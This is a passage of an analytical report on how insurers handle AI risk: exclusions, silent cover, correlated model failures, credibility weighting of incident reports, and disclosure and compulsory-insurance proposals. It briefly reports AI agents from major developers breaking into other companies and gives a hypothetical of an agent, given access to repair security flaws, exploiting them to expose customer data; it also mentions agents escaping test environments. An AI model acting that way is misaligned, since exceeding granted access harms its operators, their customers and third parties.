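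Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's AI exclusion forms, did not know how many insurers were using them when he spoke to Insurance Journal for *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). As late as November, Hunton's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* called the rollout of AI exclusions "limited". George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use the forms immediately, but his company sells cover to businesses that lose it elsewhere.

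Filings can also understate the use of exclusions because they leave out insurers in the specialist market that don't have to file their wording with states. Nobody has published the share of renewed policies that contain an AI exclusion, which would settle how widely exclusions are used.

### Cyber insurers after the summer's incidents

In late August, weeks after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies, Reuters interviewed analysts and eight insurance executives. The insurers MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies. Most insurers were explaining how existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). QBE said its cyber policies still cover the loss if AI leads to a conventional cyber incident.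 Beazley said it was developing new coverage as new AI risks emerged.

The disclosed break-ins fit fairly easily into existing cover, at least for the victims. From Hugging Face's point of view, an outsider got into its systems without permission, which is what cyber policies are for. An insurer might still argue that its definition of an attacker requires a person, but clarifying the policy wording can easily resolve that ambiguity.

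A cyber policy is much harder to apply when a company's own AI agent causes the loss. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its network to repair security flaws, but the agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the network and exposes customers' data. The company loses as much as it would have if hackers had broken in. However, most cyber policies require a security event such as unauthorised access, and the insurer could reasonably say that none occurred because the company had given the agent access.

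Some insurers were discussing narrower exclusions for cases where an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision. Others were considering exclusions for cases where one model's failure causes losses at many organisations at once. The incidents probably made these discussions happen sooner but may not have started them. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes insurers revising their wording ahead of the 2026 renewals, and they would eventually have had to review it anyway as the use of agents spread.

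### Cover that insurers have not priced

Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy neither explicitly includes nor explicitly excludes a kind of loss. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Silent cover can benefit customers, since an old policy with broad wording may pay for a loss its author didn't foresee. But the insurer hasn't charged for that loss, so its premiums can't reflect what developers disclose about it.

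The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, also put the silent share above 90% in a July 2026 study with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI. The two estimates may not be independent, because experts from brokers helped write the study. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some in the industry think such warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

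AI exclusions would make policies explicit about AI by removing the cover. In October, Nick Studer of Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that this would be a "backward step" and would cause more disputes. Marsh will advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs imposes AI exclusions. Lam argues instead that insurers might refuse customers altogether if they can't exclude a risk they can't judge. Both have a commercial interest, since Marsh represents the customers and Verisk writes the exclusions. The effect on customers depends largely on whether they can buy the lost cover separately. Businesses could buy cyber policies when ISO removed cyber risks from its general liability wording, but Trades Coverage found no equivalent AI product for building contractors among policies filed with the states.

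### Why so little cover is available to developers

Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover against errors by AI models. In October 2025, OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic was then using its own money to help pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement, five times OpenAI's cover. Lewin-Smith says that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

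Anthropic gave investors the same warning in its prospectus, which says that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). The warning is plausible, although companies have good legal reasons to overstate risks in a prospectus. AIUC's study estimates the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion, nearly seven times the size of the global cyber insurance market in 2025. That estimate is speculative because no such catastrophe has happened.

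Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. He was more worried about a failure in a widely used model that produces thousands of claims at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for up to $1 million each, and each business has a 1% chance a year of making a full claim. Expected claims are $10 million a year. If the businesses' losses are independent, claims will exceed 20 in fewer than one year in 500, so the insurer is fairly safe holding $20 million. If all 1,000 businesses instead rely on the same model, and that model has a 1% chance a year of failing for all of them, expected claims are still $10 million, but the insurer owes $1 billion in the year the model fails.

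If the insurer's capital must earn 8% a year, the premium for each business, before expenses, has to be

Independent losses: $10,000 + 8% × ($20 million − $10 million) ÷ 1,000 = $10,800

Shared failure: $10,000 + 8% × ($1 billion − $10 million) ÷ 1,000 = $89,200

Few businesses would pay $89,200 to insure against an expected loss of $10,000, so the insurer caps the cover or excludes it. Even a perfect incident report confirming the 1% figure would not change this. Insurers want AI business where losses are more familiar. Aon has described insuring AI data centres as the industry's "biggest ever opportunity".

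The AIUC study *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates.

### How specialist insurers test models

A few specialist insurers measure the risk themselves. AIUC certifies and insures AI agents. Armilla sells cover for model errors through the Lloyd's of London market. Mondaq's *Insuring AI* explains that AI specialists in that market combine liability cover with an independent evaluation of the model. They also ask for evidence such as performance monitoring and audit trails. According to the Wall Street Journal, insurers often base AI policies, such as those Munich Re sells, on simulations of how often a model makes mistakes.

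Tests of this kind work well for measuring common errors. Suppose a customer-service agent gives wrong answers in 80 of 2,000 test conversations, or 4%. The standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 2,000), or 0.44 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 3.1% and 4.9%. An insurer could then agree to pay if the error rate in use rises above 6%, which is unlikely unless the agent gets worse or its work changes.

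The same test is much less informative about rare disasters. If the agent never deletes a customer's records in 2,000 trials, its true deletion rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15%, at 95% confidence. An agent that performed a million similar tasks a year could then delete records 1,500 times. If each deletion cost $100,000, the insurer could not rule out an annual loss of $150 million, three times Munich Re's limit.

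Test results also go out of date when a developer updates the model. Hunton reports that some policies cover a model only if the customer has declared it and uses it for the declared purpose, and this may be why. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most large language models.

Not all specialist insurers test the AI systems they cover. As it prepared to launch in 2025, Testudo promised customers that they wouldn't face time-consuming audits. It insures businesses that use other companies' models, and at first declined to cover companies that develop AI or sell it as a service.

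The security measures cyber insurers require do little to prevent AI errors, which is one reason to test the model. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them (92%). Multi-factor authentication, for example, verifies who is using a system, but not whether a legal citation the system produces is real. Kenneally classified the incidents herself, and her company aims to sell underwriters better evidence, so an independent replication would be useful.

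### Whether insurers use the disclosures that laws require

No insurer appears to have said publicly that it uses published system cards or legally required incident reports to set premiums. An insurer could use one of California's confidential incident reports only if the developer shared it.

There is some sign that underwriters read evaluations. An interviewer in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) said that underwriters now ask applicants for model cards, which are similar to system cards, along with evaluation results and rules for human oversight. David Halbreich, the policyholders' lawyer being interviewed, did not dispute this. But the interviewer named no insurer, and insurers may ask for these documents without using them to set premiums. After the Hugging Face incident, a legal commentary on Mondaq listed questions for insurers to ask at renewal.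 They concerned the customer's own conduct, such as who is responsible for each agent and what it can access, and not the developer's published tests.

Underwriters have good reason to prefer these questions. A system card may show that a model can carry out a cyberattack, but the loss at a dentist's office depends more on whether its scheduling agent can open patients' files. The card should be more useful for a developer's own policy, although the developer chose and graded the tests. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* argues that without independent evaluation, underwriters are pricing uncertainty instead of risk. In the earlier premium formula, that would mean a larger uncertainty loading.

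Like breach notices for cyber insurers, public counts of AI incidents don't show how many systems ran without trouble. Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen found that four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits had grown by 29.7% to 62.2% a year. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* reports his warning that this growth partly reflects wider use of AI and more thorough reporting. For example, if incidents rise by 50% in a year while use doubles, the rate per use falls by a quarter.

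Incident counts may also mislead insurers about which losses to expect. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared AI incidents with American lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings. The incidents mainly involved misinformation, while the lawsuits mainly concerned intellectual property. An insurer that based premiums on the number of incidents could therefore charge too much for harms that seldom reach court and too little for copyright claims. RAND also identified five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across different kinds of policy, and reported that some insurers exclude AI, some cover it explicitly and others don't mention it in their policies.

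### When a safety report can cost executives their cover

Giving an insurer information can be risky for the customer. If a policy incorporates the application, the insurer may treat the customer's answers as promises. Suppose a company writes that a person approves every payment its AI agent makes, but one team has switched the approval off. The insurer could refuse a resulting claim, even if whoever completed the form didn't know about the change. Halbreich advises customers to insist on wording that limits the consequences to people who knew the answer was false.

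David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House task force on AI, has suggested that in some circumstances an insurer could use an internal safety report to deny directors' and officers' cover, which pays when somebody sues executives personally. Staff may report safety issues to their managers under the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September. Sacks meant his suggestion as a way to give the accord some force.

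Refusing to insure problems that staff had reported could make executives act on reports but also prefer not to receive any. Suppose a flaw creates a 2% chance of a $50 million claim against a company's directors, and repairing it would lower the chance to 0.5%. Their insurer would pay the claim if they had never heard about the flaw, but not if staff had reported it to them.

| What the directors do | Expected cost to them |
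|---|---|
| Receive the report and ignore it | 2% × $50 million = $1 million |
| Receive the report and repair the flaw | 0.5% × $50 million = $250,000 |
| Never receive a report | $0, because the insurer pays |

Once a report exists, the directors save $750,000 by repairing the flaw, but they would be even better off if nobody had written the flaw down. Halbreich's remedy would protect a director who didn't know about the problem even if colleagues did, so each director would still have a reason to avoid learning about it.

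Nobody has tested how strong this effect is, and Sacks described a possibility, not an insurer's practice. Directors also have reasons to want bad news early, including their reputations and the value of their shares. The threat would be weaker if insurers also refused to pay when directors had avoided finding out. If a policy contains Berkley's absolute exclusion, a report would make little difference, because the directors would already have no cover for AI claims.

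### What best explains the changes

The summer's disclosures came too late to have caused the first exclusions. ISO published its forms a year before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and filings peaked five months before that disclosure. SB 53's reporting duties began six months after ISO published the forms. Disclosure seems to have sped up the review of cyber policies in August, but insurers mostly responded by confirming that they would pay.

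Lawsuits fit the timing better. The number of AI lawsuits in the United States rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and by 137% in the last year of that period, according to the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. In 2024, the year before ISO published its forms, the number was already about 4.5 times what it was in 2021. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) notes that Testudo helped produce the research. A large percentage rise can also start from a small number. Lawsuits are also a natural explanation for Berkley's exclusion, since shareholders have sued companies over what their executives said about AI.

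But ISO's broadest form excludes more than past lawsuits can explain. The most common claims have involved patents, copyright and privacy, while the form also excludes physical injury and property damage. Insurers seem to have been preparing for claims they had not yet received. AIG told the Illinois regulator that claims involving generative AI would "likely increase over time".

Fear of correlated losses best explains why insurers would exclude these future claims instead of charging more to cover them, as the example of the shared model shows. Fenwick reports that insurers cite possible large-scale harm, the opacity of AI systems and the difficulty of modelling losses. But this evidence is mostly what insurers and brokers say, and some of the industry's conduct doesn't fit the explanation. ISO's forms exclude both an isolated mistake by one chatbot and a failure that affects thousands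 of businesses, and cyber insurers have mostly kept their cover even though a shared failure could cause them heavy losses.

The narrower exclusions that insurers were discussing in August could help show which explanation is right. If insurers exclude only failures of widely shared models and keep covering isolated errors, correlated losses were probably their main concern. If they instead exclude the kinds of claims that plaintiffs have been winning, lawsuits would be the better explanation.

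## What would an AI disclosure rule need for its reports to be priced?

To cover AI losses for a premium instead of excluding them, an insurer has to estimate how often they happen and how much they cost. An investor valuing a developer's shares needs the same estimates, and also has to estimate how much of the cost the developer will pay. A disclosure rule could supply some of these numbers. But incidents are still too few, and models change too quickly, for insurers to set premiums from incident counts alone.

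### From a count to an expected loss

A count becomes a rate only when the user divides it by exposure, the amount of activity over which the incidents happened. Car insurers use car-years. Two cars insured for six months each make one car-year, as *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a textbook chapter, explains. For AI agents, the unit could be an hour of operation. Suppose two developers report a year's incidents:

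| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 30 | 10 |
| Hours of agent operation | 60 million | 5 million |
| Incidents per million hours | 0.5 | 2 |
| Average loss per incident | $4 million | $200,000 |
| Expected loss per million hours | $2 million | $400,000 |

Developer A has three times as many incidents as Developer B, but B's agents fail four times as often per hour. Once the insurer knows what each developer's incidents cost, it should charge A five times as much per hour as B.

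Public data seldom allow this calculation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that public incident databases rarely, if ever, include exact dollar costs. It also estimates that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so the rate of incidents per use fell by about 80% over the two years. The study warns that these data are too noisy for strong conclusions, and its index mixes very different kinds of event.

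A rule meant to inform prices should therefore make developers report each incident's cost, cause and model version. They should also report how many hours their systems ran, even in years without incidents. SB 53 doesn't require incident reports to include losses or exposure. Developers could give usage figures to insurers in confidence if they consider them commercially sensitive.

### How many incidents are enough?

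Actuaries often give data full weight once an estimate of frequency has a 90% chance of being within 5% of the truth. Atkinson (2019), in *Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions*, derives the number of claims this takes:

1. If claims are independent and arrive at a steady rate, the standard deviation of their number is about √n, where n is the expected number.
2. About 90% of outcomes fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average.
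3. The standard therefore requires 1.645 × √n = 0.05 × n.
4. Solving for n gives (1.645 ÷ 0.05)², or about 1,082 claims.

An insurer with fewer claims gives them a weight Z and gives the rest to its earlier estimate:

Z = √(claims ÷ 1,082)

New estimate = Z × observed rate + (1 − Z) × earlier estimate

Forty reported incidents have a weight of √(40 ÷ 1,082), or about 19%. If the insurer had assumed one incident per million hours and the reports show two, its new estimate is 0.19 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.19, only 19% higher even though the reported rate is double the assumed one.

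The earlier estimate still has 81% of the weight. Atkinson warns that this method treats the earlier estimate as fully reliable even when it isn't, and for AI agents that estimate would be largely guesswork. Some rules are stricter about small samples, such as US pension regulations, which give a plan's own death records no weight if there are fewer than 100 deaths.

The 5% standard is only a convention, and a demanding one. With 40 independent incidents, an insurer has a 90% chance of estimating the frequency within about 26%, which is much better than no data. But a premium also depends on the size of losses. In a worked example from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2011), losses have a standard deviation of 1.5 times their average, and the number of claims needed to meet the 5% standard rises to about 3,517. Forty incidents would then get a weight of 11%. AI losses range from an invented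 refund to a wrongful-death suit, so they may vary even more.

Even these weights are too high, because the formula assumes that the underlying rate stays the same. If incidents double each year while use grows by 350%, even a perfectly measured rate from last year is 2.25 times this year's. If the 40 incidents came equally from four versions of a model, only ten concern the current version, and ten incidents get a weight of just under 10%. The older incidents are still somewhat informative if the versions share a design, but nobody knows how much less weight to give them.

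Correlated failures break the assumption that claims are independent. If each flaw in a shared model causes ten incidents at ten different customers, 40 incidents represent only four flaws. By the textbook's formula, the standard rises tenfold to about 10,820 claims, and the weight given to the 40 incidents falls to 6%. If one flaw hits every customer at once, the insurer could receive 1,082 claims and still have observed only one event, so covering more customers of the same model would not help. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three providers' models account for more than 80% of deployments. Incident reports therefore need to identify the model and the cause so that users can group related incidents.

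Insurers can sometimes price a risk with very little data. According to the same study, nuclear insurers in the 1970s put the chance of a serious accident at about 1 in 400 per reactor-year, which later experience showed was the right order of magnitude. A government report from the time put it at 1 in 20,000. The study attributes the insurers' accuracy partly to their engineers and site inspections. An estimate that rough can support a policy with a low limit and a large uncertainty loading, but insurers can't use it to distinguish a careful operator from a slightly less careful one.

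### Incident data that insurers can share

Insurers with too few claims can pool their data. If ten insurers each have 108 comparable, independent claims, each can give its own data a weight of only 32%. Together they have 1,080 claims, almost enough to give the pooled data full weight.

For decades, doctors' insurers have let American anaesthetists analyse their confidential claims files to find safer practices, through the Closed Claims Project. Doctors who adopted those practices paid 15–25% less for cover. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though other medical advances probably contributed.

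American law already lets insurers pool claims data. They often choose not to, because private data help them price risks that competitors can't. Large cyber insurers formed a data-sharing company only in 2021, 24 years after AIG's first cyber policy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that AI insurers have less to lose by sharing, since their data will be out of date within months. But pooled data that go out of date so quickly are also less valuable.

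The study recommends mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on NASA's system for reporting aviation safety problems. According to the study, developers are unlikely to volunteer near-misses that could damage their reputations. Requiring them to report near-misses would bring more to light, but it would also give staff a reason not to record them. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by barring plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but letting them prove the same facts in other ways.

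Published reports could also reveal weaknesses to attackers. The study argues that figures such as error rates and the failure rates of safety filters can't help attackers. The argument is convincing for ordinary errors but less so for filters, because a criminal could use published failure rates to choose the easiest system to attack. Insurers mostly need to know the loss, the type of cause and the exposure, so a rule could keep technical details confidential until the developer has fixed the flaw.

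Removing names also creates problems. Like California's annual summary, anonymous data would not let insurers charge one developer more than another. There are also so few large developers that readers might guess the names anyway. Giving insurers named records under a duty of confidentiality would solve both problems for them, but shareholders would still see only totals.

### A common scale for severity

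Pooled reports are comparable only if everyone classifies incidents the same way. The simplest scale would sort incidents by financial loss. Suppose 30 of the 40 incidents cost an average of $50,000, eight cost $500,000 and two cost $5 million. The total is $15.5 million, and the two worst incidents account for 65% of it. Without the scale, an underwriter would see 40 similar events and would not know that the premium depends mostly on a category with two examples.

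Developers would have an incentive to choose a low category of loss, and they might not know the true cost for years if victims sue. They should have to update the category as they learn more, and a regulator should check a sample of reports. A harmless escape from a test environment would score zero on a scale of losses, so near-misses need a separate rating for what could plausibly have happened. That rating is a judgement, so developers will dispute it.

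The cost of a failure also depends on where it happens. An agent that deletes records does far more damage in a hospital than on a test server. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) is an attempt to model this link by mapping an agent's behaviour, its setting and the customer's exposure onto the losses that an insurance contract covers. Insurers could use such a model only if reports described the setting.

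### Tests that keep up with the model

Pooled claims will always come from older models, but an evaluator can test the current one. If an agent makes a mistake in 4% of conversations, an evaluator can observe 1,082 mistakes by running about 27,000 test conversations. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes estimating how often a system fails from such tests, and how bad a failure could be from deliberate attempts to break it.

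Home and nuclear insurers already use inspections in this way, and someone other than the customer does the grading. In the United States, the Insurance Services Office scores each community's fire protection from 0 to 105.5, and home insurers use the scores to set premiums. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports.

Test results are useful to an insurer only if the test resembles real use. Developers can train a model for tasks they know will be on the test, and even a very large test may reveal little about rare disasters. An independent evaluator may also do poor work. By some estimates, more than 500 firms in the UK offer AI assurance services, but few if any have accreditation from the national body. An insurer that must pay when a test misses a flaw has good reason to hire a strict evaluator, so it matters who chooses the evaluator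 as well as who publishes the result.

The study favours quarterly testing. AIUC, the company that led it, sells certification and would profit from frequent tests. Still, the length of tasks that agents can complete has been doubling about every four months, so an annual test could miss several large changes.

### An AI item in securities filings

Investors would benefit most from reports in documents they already read. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding an AI item to Form 8-K, modelled on the item for cyberattacks. A company would have to file when an AI failure materially affected its operations, customers, compliance or finances. Examples include a model that misprices loans and the sudden loss of an outside model that a product depends on. The paper also proposes a new section of the annual report describing how the company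 uses, tests and oversees AI.

The mine-safety rule is the best evidence for this approach, because moving already public facts into securities filings seems to have drawn more attention from investors and improved safety. Strauss and colleagues also want companies to put machine-readable tags on the main facts. Software could then find year-to-year changes, which many investors missed in the *Lazy Prices* study.

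Boilerplate is a serious risk. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings made between November 2022 and September 2025. Of those a language model could classify, it rated about two-thirds positive. Most announced deals or other business news, and safety rarely appeared. SEC staff have repeatedly had to ask companies for more detail about AI in their reports. A new heading won't change this unless both the rule requires specific facts, such as the number of incidents and the hours of operation, and the SEC penalises companies that leave them out.

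The proposed trigger, material effects, would also miss incidents that investors might want to know about. A break-in at an unrelated company might cost a large developer too little to be material, and a worrying evaluation has no effect on operations until something goes wrong. Strauss and colleagues chose this trigger because courts and investors already understand the test, and they reject triggers based on "abstract capabilities". The SEC could instead list events that companies must report whatever their size, as the mining rule does. Investors would then receive some trivial reports, which the SEC's chair already complains about under existing rules.

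Securities filings also exclude most private companies. A company generally had to start reporting once it had 500 shareholders of record, until Congress raised the threshold in 2012 to 2,000, or 500 who are not accredited investors (mainly people with high incomes or wealth). Congress also stopped counting employees paid in shares. An investment vehicle with 300 backers counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues suggest counting the backers individually and requiring companies to register once they raise $1 billion privately or reach 250 shareholders.

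These rules would have covered Anthropic before it went public and would cover OpenAI while it remains private, but they would also cover many companies whose business has little to do with AI. A duty like SB 53's, which applies to frontier developers whether they are public or private, would be narrower. Private investors, lenders and insurers could use the reports even if a developer's shares weren't publicly traded.

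### Compulsory insurance

Requiring developers to buy liability insurance would give insurers a financial reason to read the reports. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favours a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks. Ideally, the largest developers would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A developer could not satisfy the mandate with a captive, an insurer it owns, because it would then be insuring itself.

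An insurer that may have to pay for a disaster has reason to demand incident reports, inspect safeguards and charge careless customers more. But insured customers have less reason to be careful. In the cases Trout collects, some insurers enforced safety codes and paid for research, while others underpriced policies to win business or encouraged customers to hide information. He concludes that insurance is most likely to reduce harm when it covers catastrophes that hurt people other than the insured firm's own customers. Trout works for AIUC, which could gain from a mandate, although he says it did not fund the paper.

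Members of a mutual insurer would pay for each other's accidents, so they would want to police each other. American nuclear operators set up a similar system after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and serious incidents became much rarer. But AI developers compete fiercely, so they would probably share safety records only with independent staff.

The main obstacle is the size of the possible losses. According to Hindustan Times, insurers that specialise in AI think the biggest developers could face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that private insurers will offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and virtually none above that. Requiring more cover than anyone sells would amount to a ban. American nuclear law deals with large losses by making insurers pay roughly the first $500 million and the industry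 collectively about the next $13 billion, with the government as a backstop. A similar backstop for AI could make cover available, but unless the government charged for it, taxpayers would be subsidising the most dangerous risks.

### Harm larger than the company

None of these reforms would make prices reflect losses that the holder doesn't bear. If a developer worth $1 trillion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion a year, but its shareholders' expected loss is at most $1 billion because they can't lose more than the company is worth.

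Expected harm: 0.1% × $10 trillion = $10 billion a year

Shareholders' expected loss: at most 0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

If courts did not hold the developer liable for half of these disasters, and its shares kept their value in those cases, shareholders' expected loss would be only $500 million. Even investors who believed every word of a perfect report would subtract no more than a tenth of the expected harm from the developer's market value.

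This affects which precautions the developer takes. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 billion a year and halves the chance of disaster. It prevents $5 billion of expected harm a year but saves shareholders at most $500 million, so a developer that cares only about its share price will reject it.

Clearer liability could raise the shareholders' expected loss from $500 million to $1 billion, but no further, because the company can't pay more than it has. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes awarding punitive damages after near-misses, while the company can still pay. If near-misses happened in one year out of ten, damages of $90 billion each time would add the missing $9 billion a year. But a court would have to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that never happened, and the developer would have an incentive to hide the near-miss to avoid paying $90 billion. Another proposal would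 make the rest of the industry pay what the responsible company cannot. If the other developers were worth $4 trillion together, victims could recover up to half of the $10 trillion.

Compulsory insurance would raise expected costs proportionally more for smaller developers. A $50 billion policy with a 0.1% annual chance of a full claim has an expected cost of $50 million a year. For the trillion-dollar company, this would raise the expected harm it pays for from $1 billion to $1.05 billion a year. For a developer worth $5 billion that poses the same danger, the amount would rise from $5 million to $55 million.

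The remaining harm is a matter for regulators and legislatures. A regulator can order the $3 billion safeguard because it prevents $5 billion of harm, regardless of its effect on the share price. A legislature can forbid a model's release until tests show that the danger is below a fixed level. Both could get the numbers wrong and will usually know less than developers, so they need reports too, including confidential ones that investors never see. Those reports must cover near-misses and harm to outsiders, which could be missing from filings required only when an event materially affects the company.
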